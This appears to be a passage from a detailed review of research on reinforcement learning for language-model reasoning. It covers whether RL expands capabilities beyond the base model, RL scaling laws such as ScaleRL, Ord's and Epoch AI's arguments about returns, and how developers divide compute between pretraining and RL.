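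Two other experiments in the study rely less on the judge. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on traces generated at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Training on later traces improved the model more, even when the judge had rejected those traces. Training on the final traces brought its single-attempt accuracy on AIME almost up to that of the model that generated them. The traces had therefore improved in some way that another model could learn from.

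The other experiment used programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, had a higher pass@k than its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at large k. However, the starting model was one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary base model could have done.

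### Longer training, combined skills and harder practice

A reward can only reinforce what a model writes, so perhaps most experiments end before the model has tried anything new. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies trained on too few kinds of task and for too few steps. They train for more steps on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. They report that new patterns of reasoning emerged, though Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss at large k (many attempts per problem). Verma saw the number of problems solved in 64 attempts fall from 20 to 19 out of 30 after ordinary training, and cancelled a longer run because of this. Verma concedes that the result is not evidence about the ProRL recipe, and a difference of one problem is weak evidence even about ordinary training.

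Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine old skills into new ones. For example, a model that can reverse a word and can also delete its vowels might learn to do one after the other.

When a problem combines many skills, making each one more reliable can in practice give a model a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about six times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time.

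Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to get started on such problems because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to solve this with a small amount of help from a teacher. They first sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones the model barely solves and the ones it never solves. They choose ten of each kind, fine-tune the model on the teacher's worked solutions, and then run GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level. They run this cycle three times.

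Across five models and three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

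Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. One of the five starting models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had scored 28.9% on the same exam. Most likely, the set-up cut off long answers. If so, training could raise the score just by teaching a model to finish sooner. Because training also used the teacher's solutions, the experiment tests imitation and reinforcement learning together. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests at 256 attempts.

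### Individual moves in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built small chess models and trained them in the same stages as a language model. They chose chess because the rules fix the legal moves and each puzzle has one best move, whereas nobody can list every possible next step of an argument in ordinary text and say which is best. They also fit a scaling law that links pretraining to the gains from reinforcement learning.

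The models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as check. In pretraining, the models learn to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the models to reason before moving. For each puzzle, a pretrained model generates several possible continuations of the game. The researchers arrange these as a tree, write the tree out as a reasoning trace made entirely of chess moves, and add the correct solution at the end. The final stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which a model receives a reward of 1 if it finds every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

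In chess, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in all four model sizes that the researchers trained with it. Pass@16 rose in the smallest, 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. These results match what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

To see why, the researchers took a 50-million-parameter model and calculated the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, it became more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, but also for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the most likely wrong move gained probability. In one of the hardest puzzles, the correct move rose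 from near the bottom to first place, but a wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

The study also tests the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the probabilities a model already assigns. Pure sharpening means raising every probability to the same power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order never changes, so sharpening alone can't make a rare correct move more likely than a common wrong one. After 750 training steps, the best-fitting single value of α was 1.35, which explained only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after training.

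This rules out uniform sharpening, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that training created entirely new moves. A move with a 4% probability before training would already appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. Making rare correct moves more likely can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal and pass@16 much less. Making wrong moves more likely lowers both, which helps explain the flat curves.

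The chess models' reasoning changed unevenly too. They considered a wider range of moves and chose better ones, but they didn't look further ahead, and they still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves.

### Which decisions and features change

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about mathematics by having a base model and its trained version write one solution together. The system samples each token from the base model unless the two models' top choices for the next token differ, in which case it uses the trained model's choice. In the 4-billion-parameter pair, they differed at about 4% of tokens. The combined system scored 18.4% on AIME, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model, so using the trained model's choice at those tokens produced about 90% of the gain.

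The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word gave 13.2% accuracy, recovering about a third of the gain. Later choices mattered more but were hard to imitate by rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks something, but making the base model write it at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Sharpening the base model's probabilities, this time with α = 4, brought no consistent gain on AIME. The gain seems to depend on making the right choice at the right point, which neither more confidence nor a habit of writing "Wait" can replace.

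The hybrid also did well when given 256 attempts at each problem. It solved 67.5% at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. This suggests that higher accuracy doesn't require the loss of variety that training usually causes. The hybrid uses both models for every token, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a product.

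Verma's measurements on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also show that reinforcement learning changes the model's predictions mostly at a few tokens. In 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, the 50% where the base model was most uncertain accounted for 99.8% of the change in log-probability, and the most uncertain 5% accounted for half of it.

A change of wording can also raise a score without improving the mathematics. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can recognise. They trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all its later versions, so that each feature had the same meaning in every version.

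About ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, formula boundaries and the starts of new steps. When Du and colleagues artificially added these features to the base model, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But this score counts only answers inside the required tags. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the tags, so the early training had mainly taught the model to put its answers inside them.

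Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy (ignoring tags) from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gives some support to the argument in *ProRL* that short runs achieve only part of what reinforcement learning can do.

Du and colleagues then took 29 grade-school problems that a related mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. They treat this as evidence that training brings out existing ability, but the test could hardly have shown anything else, because the model already solved these problems on 23.5% of its attempts. Problems that it had failed hundreds of times would have been a fairer test.

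### Search questions and small differences

Reinforcement learning might be more likely to teach a model new abilities when the model can use tools, because some tasks need several actions in the right order. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't look up both facts, no matter how many attempts it gets.

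Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. Using 200 questions, they trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate expert demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct answer. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions.

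| 100 problems of each kind | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary", and that the effect is specific to questions where one search depends on another. The numbers are too small to support such strong wording. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A base model that solves a question once in a hundred attempts would also fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so some of the "new" questions may be ones it missed by chance.

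The mathematics row shows roughly how noisy the results are. Practice at searching shouldn't have much effect on mathematics without tools, yet reinforcement learning gained three problems and lost three, and imitation had a net gain of five, which is larger than the four-question advantage behind the main claim. The gain from reinforcement learning was also the same on both kinds of search question, so the table doesn't support the claim that the gain is specific to dependent searches. On a single attempt at those questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%).

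The evidence is stronger for the comparison with imitation. On dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model didn't, and the reverse happened only once. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much more uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal because both methods used the same 200 questions. But reinforcement learning involved about 16,000 attempts at those questions, while imitation used only one demonstration of each, so the amount of training may also have mattered.

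Their explanation of the gain is more modest than their headline. They argue that reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer, and adds few new ones. Yue and colleagues propose something similar for mathematics.

### From mathematics to other fields

Even if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing skills, training on mathematics could strengthen skills that other subjects need. In the best-known direct comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. They report that reinforcement learning also helped in other fields, while imitation often made the model forget general abilities. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself,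 whereas imitation trains it to match every token of text from another source.

Wen and colleagues found less encouraging results on Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers. The DAPO model, which was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, did no better on it than its base model.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at tasks close to those it was trained on. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics by updating all its parameters. Its AIME score in thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before answering, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. A second run froze the original parameters and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), and scored 46.7%. On-policy distillation scored 47.5%. The LoRA run was shorter, so the comparison is imperfect, but how a developer applies an update may matter as much as the training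 signal.

### Which claims can both be true

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "new". A model that gives a correct chess move a probability of 3% can find it by the standard of pass@256, but will rarely choose it in a single attempt. If training makes the move its first choice, Yue and colleagues can fairly call the result better sampling, and Shen and colleagues can fairly say that training brought out a move that was nearly absent. Yuan and colleagues' argument also depends on what "new" means, because a combination of familiar steps can be a new ability for anyone who needs the whole problem solved.

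The view that the starting model already contains all the correct reasoning conflicts with the programming results if "contains" means that about a thousand attempts would find it. If it means only that the probability isn't zero, no experiment could refute it. Yue et al. and Wen et al. also disagree about how often a base model's successes after many attempts on AIME come from sound reasoning. Mathematicians could settle that by grading a sample of the solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

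The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mainly makes existing skills more reliable, which makes some problems practical to solve for the first time. Longer training, help from a teacher and tasks with answers that are hard to guess make such gains more likely. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and ran for a few thousand steps at most, so they can't show what a much larger run would achieve.

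## How reinforcement learning scales and how compute is divided

Since 2020, developers have used scaling laws to forecast what a larger pretraining run will achieve before paying for it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They named the resulting training recipe ScaleRL.

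### The ScaleRL curve

The law gives R, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, after training with an amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score climbs, so it measures efficiency. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

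To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 others for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The researchers ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and irregularly, and fitted the curve to the next part of the run. They then continued training to test the forecast.

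The study's longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half had a forecast ceiling of 64.5% and B = 1.7, and the second half stayed close to that curve. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a forecast made at 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000.

This test was easier than it sounds because the curve flattens early. Suppose a model starts at 35%, its ceiling is 65%, and it needs 5,000 GPU-hours for half of the gain. With B = 1.7, it scores 57.9% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 64.4% after 50,000 and 64.8% after 100,000. Once a run is well past its midpoint, ten times the compute removes about 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, compared with about 29% under the Chinchilla law for pretraining. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law, the usual form for pretraining, implied an eventual score of 100% when the researchers fitted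 it to the same half of the run.

The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast scores on other kinds of problem as well. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and extrapolated them to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

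They also compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. A short run therefore may not show whether a ceiling is near.

### What raises the ceiling

Some changes to training raise the final score, while others only help the model reach the same score sooner. In the first comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, numerical precision made the largest measured difference. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the update. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's clipped objective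 with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling substantially.

Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the performance the model could eventually reach, but they slowed early progress. With a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model was behind at first and ahead later, so a developer who compared the two settings in a short trial would have chosen the worse one. Generating attempts continuously while other chips trained mostly saved time rather than raising final performance. Different ways of normalising advantages made little difference.

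These effects aren't additive. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's objective, for instance, mainly lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The first comparisons lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the original recipe became unstable at around 3,500, so some of the low ceilings probably reflect training that was starting to break down. The researchers estimated a ceiling's margin of error at two percentage points, based on three repeated runs.

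Each curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) argues that better data and more accurate verifiers can raise the ceiling as well. This would explain why Cursor kept making harder tasks once its model could solve most of the old ones.

### Spending compute within a run

The number of attempts in a training run is the problems per batch, times the attempts at each problem, times the number of updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied all three in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1.6 million attempts allows 6,400 updates at eight attempts per problem, but only 100 updates at 512 attempts per problem.

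Small groups of attempts improved the model fastest at first, but their gains then levelled off, so the best group size grew with the budget. On problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best size rose to about 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On problems it initially solved at most 6% of the time, the best size stopped growing sooner. Very large groups used too much compute on problems that remained unsolved.

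Larger groups seem to help because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse at another. With eight attempts per problem, the success rate on some initially solvable problems ended near zero after training, while larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. The number of problems per batch mattered less. On the easier set, changing it moved the score by about 2%, while changing the group size moved it by 9%.

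Khatri and colleagues found that varying the group size from 8 to 32 had almost no effect. The two results are compatible, because that range is narrow and the total batch size stayed fixed.

Developers also have to divide compute between writing attempts and learning from them. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so updates account for three-quarters of the arithmetic if the model trains once on everything it writes. Writing can still take more chip time, because producing tokens one after another uses chips inefficiently. For this reason, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 processors to write attempts and 16 to train.

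When the reward comes from another model, running that model also uses compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed compute budget and compared several rewards. When simple rules scored the answers, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored each step, the best share for updates was about 44%, because scoring used part of the budget.

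Test scores gave little reason for spending compute on the scoring model. The best setting for each kind of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two mathematics benchmarks, a difference of eight questions out of 500. The preferred compute split also changed with the measure of success, so neither split is a general rule.

### Ord's case that it scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that much larger reinforcement learning runs will be worthwhile. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME problems, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference-time compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the logarithmic compute axes, but Ord estimates that each covers a hundredfold increase.

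Using 100 times as much inference-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, doubling that gain means squaring the factor of 100. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer curve, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Taken literally, the slopes of the two charts imply that a 60-point gain requires about 4,300 and 7,400 times as much compute, so Ord's round number is about the right size. Later models roughly fit the same ratio between the two kinds of compute. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many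 as GPT-5. If GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3, a tenfold increase in that compute would improve scores about as much as tripling inference-time compute.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, using the hundredfold jump in compute between earlier GPT models as the yardstick. Other researchers estimate that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times the inference-time compute. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take a million times the compute. That figure is very sensitive to the ratio, and would fall to about 30,000 if reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many.

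So far the poor return on reinforcement learning compute has hardly mattered, because developers started with so little of it. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other companies were close. He wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might be worthwhile, but that it would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

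He expected developers to rely increasingly on inference-time compute, which users pay for every time they run the model. He thought most of the gain already came from it. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of a given length, but it mainly let models make good use of much longer traces, about 30 times longer in one early example.

### How much one reward teaches

Ord connects the poor returns to how little information a reward gives the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. A trained model can already guess much of the text, so the next token gives it only about 3 bits.

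A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for the whole attempt. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the figure for pretraining. Over a million tokens, as in a long agent task, it is about 1/3,000,000. The reward averages a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage over reinforcement learning, because much of the information in ordinary text is impossible to learn. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats equals 2.8 bits per token, close to the essay's figure. But under its scaling law, most of that is unpredictable, and a better model could learn only about 0.36 bits. Counting only those bits reduces pretraining's advantage about eightfold, to a factor that is still in the thousands.

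Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a repair worked is more useful to a programming agent than knowing the exact wording of a careless web comment. The essay acknowledges this and notes that partial credit could carry more than one bit. Cursor's hints and on-policy distillation go further by giving feedback on individual tokens.

The essay suggests that sparse rewards may limit breadth more than depth. Pretraining on the whole web improves thousands of skills that nobody chose, whereas reinforcement learning may mainly improve the tasks that developers choose for training. This is consistent with Cheng, Huang and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others. But the variety of tasks also matters, so information per token can't fully explain the difference.

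### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that when a model can already solve a task with enough attempts or a long enough trace, more inference-time compute is often cheaper than more training. It disputes Ord's two most important conclusions, that reinforcement learning will keep giving poor returns and that users will bear a lasting cost.

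There is little data on returns. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and both charts describe early OpenAI models. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch notes that ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's on comparable tests. A better method that doubled the slope of Ord's line would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. Khatri and colleagues' result shows that the slope can change, but they used far less compute than OpenAI, so it doesn't establish the slope for the largest models.

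Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Costs fall as smaller models learn from larger ones (distillation), traces get shorter and chips improve. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because distilled models tend to do better on them than in other work.

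The exchange rate between training and inference compute also doesn't hold for tasks that a model can't do at all. Epoch says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some long software tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference-time compute. An agent that loses track of its plan after an hour won't necessarily finish a day's work even if it is given a week.

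Ord's warning about costs seems right when new abilities first appear, and Epoch's reply seems right about those costs a year or two later. The long-run returns to reinforcement learning are uncertain because the companies with the best evidence don't publish their curves.

### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Neither argument says how a developer should divide a training budget. Shen and colleagues studied this with their chess models, by starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. They tested 36 combinations and found this relationship:

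R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The pretraining loss determines the score at the reference amount, with a lower loss giving a higher score. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute then adds a fixed number of points, g. More pretraining tokens increase g, and so do more parameters, to a lesser extent.

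Suppose a weak checkpoint scores 30% at a reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a stronger one scores 40% and gains 6. With a hundredth of that compute, they score 22% and 28%. The stronger checkpoint's lead therefore grows from 6 points to 10 as compute rises to the reference amount. In this sense, pretraining and reinforcement learning each make the other more valuable.

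For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. Shen and colleagues then used the law to search for the best share at other model sizes, and found about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. These shares are best for accuracy on one attempt. For solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

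Reinforcement learning's share of compute rises because pretraining has diminishing returns. If the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning are both roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, the best ratio between their budgets equals the ratio of their gains per tenfold increase in compute. For example, if ten times the pretraining would add 12 points and ten times the reinforcement learning would add 4, reinforcement learning should get a third as much compute as pretraining, or 25% of the total. If the gain from pretraining falls to 8 points, the best share for reinforcement learning rises to 33%.

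To check the pattern outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints on worked solutions, then trained each with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As in chess, checkpoints with a lower loss scored higher afterwards, and those with more pretraining improved faster. They used only one model size, so the experiment did not test the effect of N or the best division of compute.

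The percentages are much less certain than the pattern. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 16,000 times as much compute as the largest chess pretraining run. The straight line also has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts impossible scores. It already fitted badly on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. Only the smallest model's training run was long enough to estimate a ceiling from.

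Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, give another reason not to assume that the share keeps rising. They analysed a very simple network that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all are right. With six decisions, a network that gets each one right half the time earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 53% for one that is right 90% of the time. Pretraining and fine-tuning make rewards common enough to learn from.

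In this model, the best split of compute always gave pretraining the largest share. The share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell, because longer fine-tuning improved the score that reinforcement learning could eventually reach. Noisier fine-tuning examples shifted compute back to reinforcement learning. The chess study used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout, so it could not have detected this effect. However, a single-layer network is weak evidence about language models, and the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining good examples.

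The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an experiment in which Cursor trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on three different amounts of additional code, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. The lower a version's loss on Cursor's own code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterward. Three checkpoints are too few to establish a formula, but they extend the pattern to coding agents. During Composer 2's own reinforcement learning, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose, whereas the larger chess models improved mainly on single attempts.

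### What developers have disclosed

Few companies say how they divide their compute, and the available figures measure different things.

| Model | Disclosed or estimated division |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining |
| Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning about equal to pretraining |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model |
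| Composer 2.5 | 85% of all compute went into Cursor's further training |

The figure for R1-Zero comes from Khatri and colleagues, who compared GPU-hours. Ord read the Grok 4 figure off a chart in xAI's launch video. Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model as Composer 1.

The 85% for Composer 2.5, from Cursor's *Composer* product page, is the newest figure and the easiest to misread, because it combines further pretraining on code with reinforcement learning and the page doesn't separate them. The other 15% is the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2 and K2.5. By the usual rule, pretraining Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so Cursor would have added about 3 × 10²⁵.

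Moonshot had already paid for the base model and released it publicly, so Cursor could spend its whole budget on improving the model. A company that also has to pay for pretraining would spend a smaller share of its budget on reinforcement learning.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or chip time. If reinforcement learning uses chips half as efficiently as pretraining, a run that devotes 25% of its arithmetic to reinforcement learning spends 40% of its chip time on it.

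All these percentages describe final training runs, which are a small part of what developers spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods of about a year ending in 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates suggest that developing a good training recipe takes more compute than the final run, though they are rough, particularly for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the training cost.

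### Replacing pretraining or multiplying its value

Reinforcement learning can replace some pretraining when a developer only needs a particular score on a particular kind of task. A smaller model with more reinforcement learning may match a larger one with less, but only up to the smaller model's performance ceiling. In the ScaleRL experiments, Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and eventually scored much higher. The two models differed in more than size, but if the fitted ceilings are right, the 8-billion-parameter model could not have caught up through further training on the same problems.

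The chess, mathematics and coding experiments all suggest that the gains from a better base model and from reinforcement learning multiply, since the same reinforcement learning produced larger gains when the base model was better. These experiments covered narrow subjects in which a program can check the answers. Without such a check, a better base model may still help, but there is less benefit for reinforcement learning to multiply.

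Ord's pessimistic exchange rate also leads to a mixed budget. If a hundred times the pretraining is worth a million times the reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in pretraining gains three times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Assuming that these gains add together and that each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, the best share for reinforcement learning is 25%, within the range that Shen and colleagues found. Increasing both budgets tenfold would gain a third more than increasing pretraining alone. The best share rises to 40% if better methods double the returns to reinforcement learning. Ord may therefore be right that reinforcement learning can't drive progress by itself, but it should still get a large share of the training budget.

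Cursor's next step fits this view. The company spent most of Composer 2.5's compute on further training of a base model from another developer. It then announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.
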